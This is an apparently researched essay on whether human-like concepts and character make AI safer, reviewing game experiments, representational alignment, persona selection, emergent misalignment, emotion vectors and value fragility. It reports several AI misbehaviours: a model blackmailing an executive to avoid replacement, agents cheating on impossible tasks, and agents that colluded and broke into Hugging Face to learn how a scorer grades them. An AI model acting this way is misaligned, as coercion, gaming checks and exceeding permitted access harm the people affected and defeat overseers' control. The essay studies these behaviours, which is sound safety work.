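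Language models should have an advantage in these games because they were trained on an enormous amount of text about fairness, promises and taking turns. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had several models play short repeated games with each other, with simple strategies and with people. The models scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4 always defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once.

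GPT-4 did worse in games where the players want to choose the same thing but prefer different things. Suppose we both get nothing unless we match. Matching on my favourite is worth 10 to me and 7 to you, and matching on yours is worth 7 to me and 10 to you. If we alternate between the two together, we each average 8.5. If you alternate but I always choose my favourite, we match only half the time, so I average 5 and you average 3.5. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its favourite even when its partner was alternating. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated better, including with people.

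Like the psychopathic offenders, GPT-4 had the concepts it needed but didn't use them until prompted. A model's ability to describe how people cooperate is therefore weak evidence that it will cooperate the same way.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the much more capable models that have replaced it may not make the same mistakes. A harder problem to fix is that experiments with language models usually compare models or instructions that differ in skill as well as in human-likeness, so we can't tell whether the human-likeness helped.

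### How researchers compare concepts

Concepts are harder to compare than moves in a game because nobody can see them. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews a common solution, comparing what people and machines judge to be similar. Researchers ask people to rate the similarity of every pair in a set of items. They get a model's ratings either by asking it or by comparing the lists of numbers it uses to represent the items internally. They then calculate how closely the two sets of ratings correlate.

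Here is an invented example with three animals, rated from 0 to 10:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and shark | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Dolphin and cow | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Shark and cow | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Model A rates every pair higher than people do, but its ratings have a correlation of 0.98 with theirs because it gives its higher and lower ratings to the same pairs. Model B's correlation is only 0.09. Real studies use many more items. 100 animals, for example, would make 4,950 pairs (100 × 99/2).

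But model B's grouping isn't wrong, since dolphins and cows are both mammals and a zoologist might also group them together. A low correlation shows that a model sorts things differently from the people in the study, which may be because it has more information than they do. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that models that are better at recognising objects often match human similarity judgments less closely. They also found that most vision models match people poorly, but that a fairly simple mathematical adjustment can bring them much closer. The models may therefore contain much of the information that people use but weight it differently.

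### Whether human-like concepts help a model learn

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) tested how well 491 computer vision models could learn a new task from a few examples. The models whose concepts were either most or least like people's did well, while those in between did worst.

It may seem odd that a very unlike model could do well. One way to see how this is possible is to imagine someone who answers yes-or-no questions and agrees with you with probability p. If you know p, each answer gives you

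1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about your own answer. That is one full bit if they always agree with you and also one full bit if they always disagree, because you can simply reverse what they say. If they agree half the time, you learn nothing. Something systematically different can therefore be as useful as something similar.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that the most human-like models coped better with misleading pictures and unfamiliar conditions. They concluded that human-like concepts are often sufficient for learning well from limited data but not necessary. These findings are about learning to classify pictures, so we can't apply them directly to cooperation, but they do undermine the general assumption that a mind with very different concepts must generalise badly.

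Existing models differ in many ways at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues made existing vision models more human-like and tested them before and after. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used its judgments to adjust other models. The adjusted models' similarity judgments matched people's more closely. The models also did better on several other tasks, including some with pictures unlike those in their training. This is stronger evidence that human-like concepts are useful. But the adjustment also gave the models extra information about the world, so they may have improved because of that information rather than because they became more human-like.

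Language models share many of our broad categories. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared them with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models generally put items in the right categories but were much worse at judging which items were typical (most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is). The researchers suggest that language models compress information more aggressively than people do, while human concepts keep details that make them more flexible. An AI could therefore use the word "bird" correctly in ordinary conversation and still have a somewhat different concept of a bird.

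Whether this matters for safety depends on which concepts differ. A measure that averages over thousands of everyday objects could easily miss a difference like the one between honesty and Carlsmith's schmonesty. For example, a model's concepts of birds and furniture might match ours perfectly even though its concept of consent differs.

### Learning human values from fewer examples

Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested concepts more closely related to cooperation. They asked people to judge the morality of various actions, and collected ratings of how similar the actions were from both people and several language models. They had artificial agents choose actions and rewarded them according to people's moral judgments. Agents that used similarity ratings closer to people's made fewer harmful choices while learning what people approved of. The result also held for other values, such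 as honesty and fairness.

Judging similarity as humans do helps an agent because it can't try every action. Suppose it learns that hitting a stranger is wrong. If it treats kicking a colleague as similar, it can avoid that without trying it first. If it treats hitting a tennis ball as more similar, it will avoid playing tennis and may still kick the colleague.

As an invented example, suppose people would sort 1,000 harmful actions into 20 groups. An agent with exactly the same groups might need only one mistake in each, or 20 in total, to learn that all the actions are harmful. An agent that saw no similarities between the actions might have to try all 1,000. This is a good reason to want human-like concepts in an AI that learns our values through experience, especially if some mistakes are irreversible.

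The experiment rewarded the agents for choosing what people approved of, which gave them a motive to do so. It therefore tested only how quickly they learned, and doesn't show that an AI will care about what it learns.

### Copying a person's reasoning

In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should learn how to build AI systems that reason as their users do and explain that reasoning truthfully. One of their examples is a doctor who must use AI to decide which dying patient gets a kidney. The doctor can have a system that decides as she would when calm and rested, or one that makes similar decisions for reasons she understands but finds foreign. They claim that some people may trust only the first kind of system to act for them when the stakes are high, though they don't claim that it always decides better.

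Keswani and colleagues argue, among other things, that people understand each other's thinking by comparing it with their own, so familiar reasoning should be easier to check. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that people can more easily predict a partner that reasons in human-like ways, and that this should take less mental effort. They add that it is unclear which kinds of work would benefit most. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether human-like reasoning makes an AI's explanations easier to understand.

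They also surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary systems described as equally accurate. One couldn't explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third explained them accurately and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. A clear majority preferred the third in 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail decisions and military targeting, but people cared much less about how an AI predicted the weather.

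The wording probably favoured the third system, since most people would choose something thoughtful and informed over something foreign, whatever they thought about human reasoning. The participants also stated their preferences without using any of the systems. The survey is decent evidence that people like the idea of an AI that reasons as they do, but it is no evidence that they would make better decisions with one.

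Keswani and colleagues reject the objection that neural networks already think like us because they imitate the brain. They argue, citing Shani and colleagues' findings, that a system can resemble a network of neurons without reasoning like a person, which seems right. They also respond to the objection that people should judge an AI by its results and not by how it got them. They agree that accuracy matters a great deal, but reply that people may still refuse to use a system they don't trust, or may want it to act for reasons they consider ethical. That is a good reason to study human-like reasoning if the aim is to get people to use AI, but a weaker one if the aim is to make AI safe, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

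Critics also worry that an AI restricted to human reasoning would be less accurate, or would need too much data about each user. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why it must be less accurate. To reduce the data needed, they would start with narrow tasks and ask people to explain their choices. They don't want the AI to copy everything people do. If a manager sincerely values candidates from varied universities but keeps hiring graduates of elite ones, the AI should point out the conflict and ask her which to follow, because she might not endorse her own habit.

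A more serious problem is that a partner who thinks like you will probably make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI each miss 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1% of tumours. If the AI misses exactly the same ones as the doctor, they still miss 10% together. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar reasoning can catch errors people miss. Doctors don't automatically get this benefit, though, since they may overrule the AI when it is right. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

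Some of Keswani and colleagues' evidence is about values. They cite research on military medics, who said they would let another medic decide whom to treat first even if that medic would take more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored which side a patient was on often refused to let someone decide who treated their own side first. People can reject a colleague who reasons exactly as they do because that colleague wants different things.

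### What happens when betrayal pays

The kitchen experiments can't test restraint because both chefs receive the same points. Neither can gain by cheating, so an agent without shame cooperates as well as one with it. The experiments on concepts have the same limitation, since a vision model gains nothing by misclassifying an image.

Diplomacy does reward betrayal, and the penalty for departing from human play could in principle work a bit like shame. Suppose that people in a certain position betray their ally 5% of the time and keep faith 95% of the time. By the formula for the best compromise, a program is more likely to betray than not only if it gains more than

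λ · ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94λ.

If λ is 0.1, betrayal becomes the more likely choice only when it gains the program about 29 percentage points of the total score. With the value of 0.0001 that Diplodocus mostly used for its own moves, a gain of 0.03 percentage points is enough. Keeping a program close to human behaviour could therefore make it more loyal, but this constraint was very weak in the program that did best in the tournament. A high λ would also make a program more likely to betray others in positions where people usually do.

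Even this would be a fairly weak test, because betrayal is part of Diplomacy. In repeated games such as Crandall's, cheating does break an understanding between the players, but the victim can usually retaliate in the next round. To find out whether human-likeness makes an AI show restraint, researchers would need to give it something worth taking and a partner who couldn't retaliate. They would also need to vary its concepts and its drives separately. For example, they could compare two systems with equally human-like concepts, only one of which had anything like sympathy, though nobody yet knows how to build the sympathetic one reliably.

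## How human-like current AI systems are, and whether that has made them safer

Nobody has run that comparison, but developers have trained language models on human writing for years, so we can at least look at how the models behave. They seem to have picked up more from people than a writing style, and some of it has made them more dangerous.

### A character that training selects

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why AI assistants often act like people. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They note that an assistant could be a rigid pattern-matching program, an alien, or something like a digital human. They find the last picture the most useful, as long as we apply it to a character that the language model writes and not to the model itself.

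A language model learns to write characters in pre-training. Suppose it is continuing a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Predicting what David does requires some grasp of what each of them knows and wants. Because the training text contains a huge number of real people, fictional characters and robots, the model learns to simulate many kinds of characters, called personas.

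In post-training, developers present conversations as a script between a user and "the Assistant", and reward the model for writing good lines for the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this mainly teaches the model which character it is writing. Each training example makes characters who would have answered that way more probable. The model can still learn new skills at this stage, such as using a particular piece of software.

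This works roughly like Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | first character) / P(answer | second character).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Assistant has a 1% chance of being a saboteur and a 99% chance of being a conscientious programmer. A saboteur would deliberately put a security hole in code half the time, and a conscientious programmer would do so by accident 1% of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. Real training changes a model much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only updates probabilities like this.

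### How insecure code made a model malicious

In a study published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions that way. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how common the misaligned answers were.

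They also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a computer security class. This model didn't become misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The persona selection model explains the difference, because a conscientious programmer and a saboteur would both supply insecure code for a class. The two probabilities in the formula are then about equal, and the odds hardly change. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

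Other researchers have found the same effect with different training data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which models from three other families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It also notes that a misaligned model may still refuse directly harmful requests. A developer who tested only for refusals could therefore miss the change.

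The damage is uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted its score on each question afterward. This suggests that the training brings out something the model had already learned. None of the other training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere.

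In this case, human-like generalisation made the model more dangerous. Writing bad code is linked to wanting to enslave people only because a person who would sabotage a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways. A mind that generalised in a less human way might have learned only to write bad code.

It can also make models safer, because developers can't write an example for every situation and have to hope that good behaviour spreads to the situations they didn't cover. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

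A small choice in training might therefore matter a lot. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say "I have no instructions" or "I can't share my instructions". Both answers keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the first to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things, because a liar would give that answer.

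### Other signs of a human-like character

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and it seemed to reason worse when it wrote that way. Developers had no obvious reason to reward any of this behavior.

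Some of the characters that AI models learn to imitate are fictional robots. Researchers once wrote the first line of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that its goal was to make paperclips. Anthropic had presumably never trained it to want paperclips, so it probably took the idea from writing about dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to an actress, who can play a drunk without being drunk, and these examples don't rule this out. Evidence from inside the models is more informative. Researchers can break a model's activity down into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads stories about characters who hide their thoughts. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment,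 researchers found a feature that made the model behave worse when they turned it up and better when they turned it down. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

The model therefore seems to play the Assistant using some of the same features it uses to represent characters in stories. How much it reuses is less certain. Marks and colleagues point out that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

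Models also make mistakes that no ordinary person would make. Some that are good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can get some models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think the model in these cases is trying to play a human-like character and doing it badly, like a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a chemist who gets it wrong.

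That may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour only shows poor acting, almost nothing could count against it. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which mistakes a model will make. A model that plays its character badly can also do harm that the character would never have chosen, as the gibberish strings show.

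### What might be behind the character

Even if the Assistant is kind, something else might control what it does. People who worry about this often draw the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the model has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant because that is useful, and could stop when circumstances changed.

The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person in that simulation. On this view, the model has no goals of its own, so any goals the AI pursues are the Assistant's. If this is true, making the AI safe mostly means giving the Assistant a good character.

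Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the model might learn to detect when someone is getting bored and switch to a more entertaining character. None of the characters would want to keep the user hooked, but the system as a whole would act as if it did, so studying each character's values wouldn't reveal the problem.

One experiment shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to ask for a simple probability calculation or for help poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than reply as the Assistant. It gave the result that led to the harmless request 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model mostly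 showed no preference before post-training.

So the trained model is doing more than predicting how coins land. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view would suggest, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the other parts it writes. Either way, the preference here is a good one.

Marks and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect most of the model's goal-directed behaviour to come from the character it plays. Pre-training has already taught the model to simulate people pursuing goals, and adapting this ability is probably easier than building a new one through further training. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did with DORA, which learned Diplomacy without data from human games.

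The character might therefore matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, which is similar to Byrnes's forecast that imitation will stop protecting us. The scenario AI 2027 describes how this could happen. In it, training for results gradually changes an honest assistant's idea of honesty, until it no longer considers a convenient phrase a lie. The assistant first gathers information and resources to be more helpful, and later wants them for their own sake. Marks and colleagues say that personas didn't seem to become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is their impression, not a measurement, and they are unsure whether it will last.

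### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Emotions are a natural place to look for evidence that models have inherited anything like human drives. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern, which is associated with a particular emotion such as fear, an emotion vector.

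The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the fear vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even if nothing else in the message changes. The vectors are also arranged rather like human emotions. The main dimension along which they differ has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotional writing might show the same thing.

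The patterns also affect what the model does. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. Then, while the model read some of the options, they artificially strengthened an emotion vector, a technique called steering. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time in the first case and about 15% in the second.

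Anthropic's summary of the study (2026) describes how emotion vectors affected serious misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering the model with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while the "calm" vector made it less common. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

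Some of the other results are also recognisably human. Moderate anger made blackmail more likely, but extreme anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also increased blackmail, so nervousness seems to have restrained the model. We can't tell whether it worked like the shame in Byrnes's account or like the fear of a failed attempt in Carlsmith's.

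The patterns change the model's choices as well as its words, so the model is doing somewhat more than the actress who only sounds drunk. But this doesn't show that the model feels anything, and the patterns may work quite differently from human emotions. They mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage. When Claude writes a story, for instance, the patterns follow the character's emotions for a while. The researchers found no continuous pattern of activity that would amount to a lasting mood.

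The study is better evidence that models have inherited reactions such as panic than that they have inherited the social drives Byrnes cares about. It doesn't show whether Claude would treat people well if it had nothing to be desperate or nervous about. It does suggest that human-like emotions could be useful to developers, who could watch for rising desperation as a warning sign. They couldn't rely on the model's words to detect it, because steering the model toward desperation sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

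### Whether misbehaviour has served recognisable goals

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (November 2025), Carlsmith claimed that AI misbehaviour up to then didn't seem to come from alien goals. He accepted that AIs had deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. But he thought they mostly did so to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or because they had slipped into a different human-like character, though some may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a goal that was itself strange, but warned that this could change fast.

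Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that blackmail is an extreme form of ordinary human bargaining. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to each other in four basic ways: by sharing, by rank, by keeping things equal, and by price. Blackmail combines rank and price, because the blackmailer uses power over the victim to sell silence on imposed terms. They place it on a continuum with unequal treaties, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopoly. Language models are trained on text about all of these, so they may use the same tactics when they hold damaging information and face a threat.

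Sornette and colleagues argue that an AI could be dangerous without any alien goals, just by using familiar human tactics faster and on a larger scale. This is a useful reply to anyone who treats human-likeness as a safety feature. But their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and almost anything an AI did to people would resemble something in human history. They also think the hope of eliminating such behaviour completely is largely illusory. Even if they are right, it matters a great deal whether the behaviour occurs 22% of the time or rarely, although a model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test.

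The best evidence that current models are strange comes from their written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI that included reasoning by OpenAI's o3. Parts were barely English, and the model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that no ordinary writer would. It also sometimes mentioned "watchers". Carlsmith says the reasoning gives him a "fairly creepy" sense of a strange, alien mind, though he thinks it is an open question how to interpret it.

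Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning unreadable without giving the model any strange goal. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable, and the model may drift into a private shorthand. A doctor whose notes are hard to read still wants to cure you, but people can ask the doctor what the notes mean. If models' reasoning becomes unreadable, we will lose one of the main ways of checking whether their goals are recognisable, and the absence of alien goals in the record will be much weaker evidence that the models have none.

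### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

The largest test of Carlsmith's claim came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

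OpenAI had given each agent a computer-security task and told it to use one method. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks couldn't be solved with the assigned method. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would grade them.

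They had already found a way to get the answer to every task within hours. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so they could have just handed in the answers.

The agents' motives are easy to understand, since people who face an impossible exam are also tempted to cheat. The agents also seemed delighted to have company. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, and others pressured them to. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents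 wanted to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Carlsmith's claim therefore still holds, but it is much less comforting than it may have sounded. Like the German policemen at Józefów, though with far less terrible results, the agents went along with their group even though they knew they were doing wrong. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. If the agents had something like a social drive, it didn't extend beyond each other to the people whose systems they were breaking into.

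Their degree of commitment is less familiar. Plenty of students cheat, but very few would spend days breaking into a company to find out how an exam is marked. A familiar motive can lead to very strange behaviour when there is no embarrassment, tiredness or other restraint to limit it.

The agents' motives are also uncertain. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their loyalty may have come from that training rather than from imitating people. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident, to read the transcripts. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which could make their motives look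 more reasonable than they were.

The incident wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which is probably necessary to find out where such motives come from.

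### What developers are aiming for

Anthropic chose a fairly human-like design. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long document describing the character it wants the model to have. The constitution considers training an AI to have no values of its own and only to conform to an outside authority. It rejects this partly because an AI that stopped conforming would have no other ethics to fall back on. It also argues that such an AI would be less human-like in general. Anthropic worries about moving further from human-like minds than it has to, because we have experience with them and very little with alien ones.

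This argument about prediction is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a familiar kind of mind is safe, and the constitution doesn't rely on human-likeness for safety. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, but may refuse to take part in things it considers wrong. Harms, who wants AI to value human control and nothing else, would presumably object to this mixture.

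Other developers are warier of making AI seem human. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that appear conscious, because people would become attached to them and demand rights for them. Joanne Jang, who worked on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, wrote that year that ChatGPT should be warm without implying that it has an inner life. Both worried mostly about how a human-like AI would affect its users, not about whether it would turn against them.

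Marks and colleagues think that training a model to deny having emotions could backfire. If we met a warm, personable man who insisted that he had no emotions, we would suspect him of hiding them. A model trained to write such a character might learn to portray the Assistant as dishonest, or as resentful of its developer. They would rather teach the model that the Assistant is comfortable with its situation, and they recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status whether or not it does. The risk of backfiring is a prediction from their theory, and researchers could test it by training two copies of a model that differ only in how they talk about their emotions.

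Marks and colleagues don't want a completely human-like character either. People resist death and brainwashing, but the researchers want the Assistant to be comfortable with being switched off or retrained, and to cope with having no lasting memory and many copies. Few fictional characters are like this, so the researchers propose writing new ones and adding them to the training text. The experiment with descriptions of well-behaved AIs suggests that this could help, but nobody knows how much of such a character would remain after extensive training for results.

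## How close the match must be when an AI has great power

Suppose enough of that character did remain for an AI to want almost what we want. Whether that is close enough depends on the AI's power. You can live next door to someone whose values differ slightly from yours, but the same difference might be fatal in an AI that could rearrange the whole world to suit itself.

### Losing everything by leaving out one thing

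Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, because our values have several parts and losing just one can ruin everything. A mind with all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about how discovery and friendship feel, but not about whether they were real, might spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries without making any. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

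He doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". So even Yudkowsky seems to think that a mind could lack many human qualities and still be worth having around. But nobody has a complete list of the qualities it would need, and he calls his own attempt at one a fool's errand.

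The cheesecake-loving superintelligence illustrates that a clever mind needn't dislike repetition. Someone who cared only about taste and had to choose from 50 dishes for 10,000 dinners could try each dish four times, then eat their favorite for the remaining 9,800. Humans get bored, so we want variety even when we know which dish is best.

Other people find the argument narrow-minded, because a galaxy full of strange beings with their own interests might be wonderful. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he expects this if things go right. But the desire for a varied and surprising universe is a human value, and an AI without it would have no reason to create one. This is a good reply to anyone who would let the future take care of itself, but it doesn't show how closely an AI's values must match human ones.

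### Sharing out a hundred units

Suppose ten things matter equally to us, and we would divide 100 units of resources among them by giving each 10. An AI divides the resources instead. It values nine of the things as we do and is indifferent to the tenth.

We also need a rule for how good a given division is for us. If losing any one thing ruins everything, as in Yudkowsky's examples, we can use the geometric mean of the ten amounts:

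V = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10).

This is 10 when every share is 10, and 0 when any share is 0. If plenty of one thing can instead make up for the lack of another, we could add the square roots of the shares, which gives 31.6 when every share is 10.

| What the AI does | Geometric mean (best possible 10) | Sum of square roots (best possible 31.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores one thing, but must keep every share between 8 and 12 | 9.97 | 31.6 |
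| Ignores one thing, with no limits | 0 | 30.0 |
| Gives one thing a hundredth of its proper weight, with no limits | 7.0 | 30.3 |
| Gives everything to one favourite, with no limits | 0 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the AI gives the neglected thing 8 units and the others about 10.2 each, and we would hardly notice anything wrong. In the second row, the AI has the same values but more freedom, and it gives the neglected thing nothing. We then lose everything by the first rule but only about 5% by the second.

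In the third row, the AI cares very slightly about the tenth thing and divides its resources in proportion to how much it cares. The tenth thing gets only 0.11 units, but this is enough to save 70% of the value by the stricter rule. A little concern for the right thing can therefore preserve a lot of value. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that pursuing slightly wrong goals extremely hard leads to a worthless world, but he makes an exception for goals that give real weight to something exactly right. He says fragility may also not apply to an AI that cares a little about how things go by other people's standards, whatever those are, though he suspects that the right sort of niceness is a narrow target too.

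The AI in the last row makes a different kind of mistake. It values all ten things, but treats them as interchangeable and thinks one is 1% better than the rest, so it spends all 100 units on that one. The result is terrible even though no value is missing, because the AI is wrong about how the values combine. The mind that never gets bored makes the same mistake when it replays its favourite experience.

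Human values probably combine in a mixture of ways. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of everything else, since joy that nobody feels is worth nothing. Music seems to add value, so a future without it would be worse but not worthless. Some people also care mainly about preventing something bad. Someone who only wanted to prevent suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips, which can't suffer. So an AI's values could be wrong in many ways without disaster, but we can't tell which ways are safe without knowing much more about how our own values combine.

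### Why a harder search might break a good approximation

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) looks for a more general argument that slightly wrong values are dangerous. The closest he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Among ordinary options, the AI's values and ours mostly favour the same things.
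2. A very powerful AI searches a far larger set of options.
3. In that larger set, its preferences and ours no longer go together.
4. Its favourite option is therefore likely to be about as good for us as an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to us.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, because imperfect agreement between the two sets of preferences isn't enough to make us lose out. Suppose the AI's scores and ours both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. An option that is 5 standard deviations above average for the AI will then be about 4.5 above average for us, and the harder the AI searches, the better we do. We lose out only if the correlation breaks down among extreme options, which does happen. For example, a warmer room is usually more comfortable between 10 and 25 degrees, but a heater that kept maximising warmth would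 make the room hot enough to kill you.

Carlsmith says that somebody needs to explain in much more detail when and why the correlation breaks down. He thinks Russell's remark that planners set neglected variables to extreme values is far from enough. The example of the hundred units supports him. The AI with no limits always sets the share it ignores to zero, the most extreme value possible, but we lose everything under one rule and very little under the other.

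Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that you could call human faces "fragile" because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. If values are like faces in this respect, training is more likely to get every value slightly wrong than to miss one completely. This point seems to deserve more attention than it gets. However, face programs produce typical faces, and nobody asks them to search for the most face-like picture possible. Grace's point therefore makes missing values less likely, but it doesn't show that slightly wrong values would still be good enough when an AI searches hard for whatever best satisfies them.

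Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI whose values nearly matched ours would still produce a much less valuable future. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes, and says that the value of the resulting future falls rapidly as the definition is altered. Whether it does surely depends on which bytes change. He now expects today's methods to miss by much more than a few bytes, so the argument about near misses matters mainly to people who think training works fairly well.

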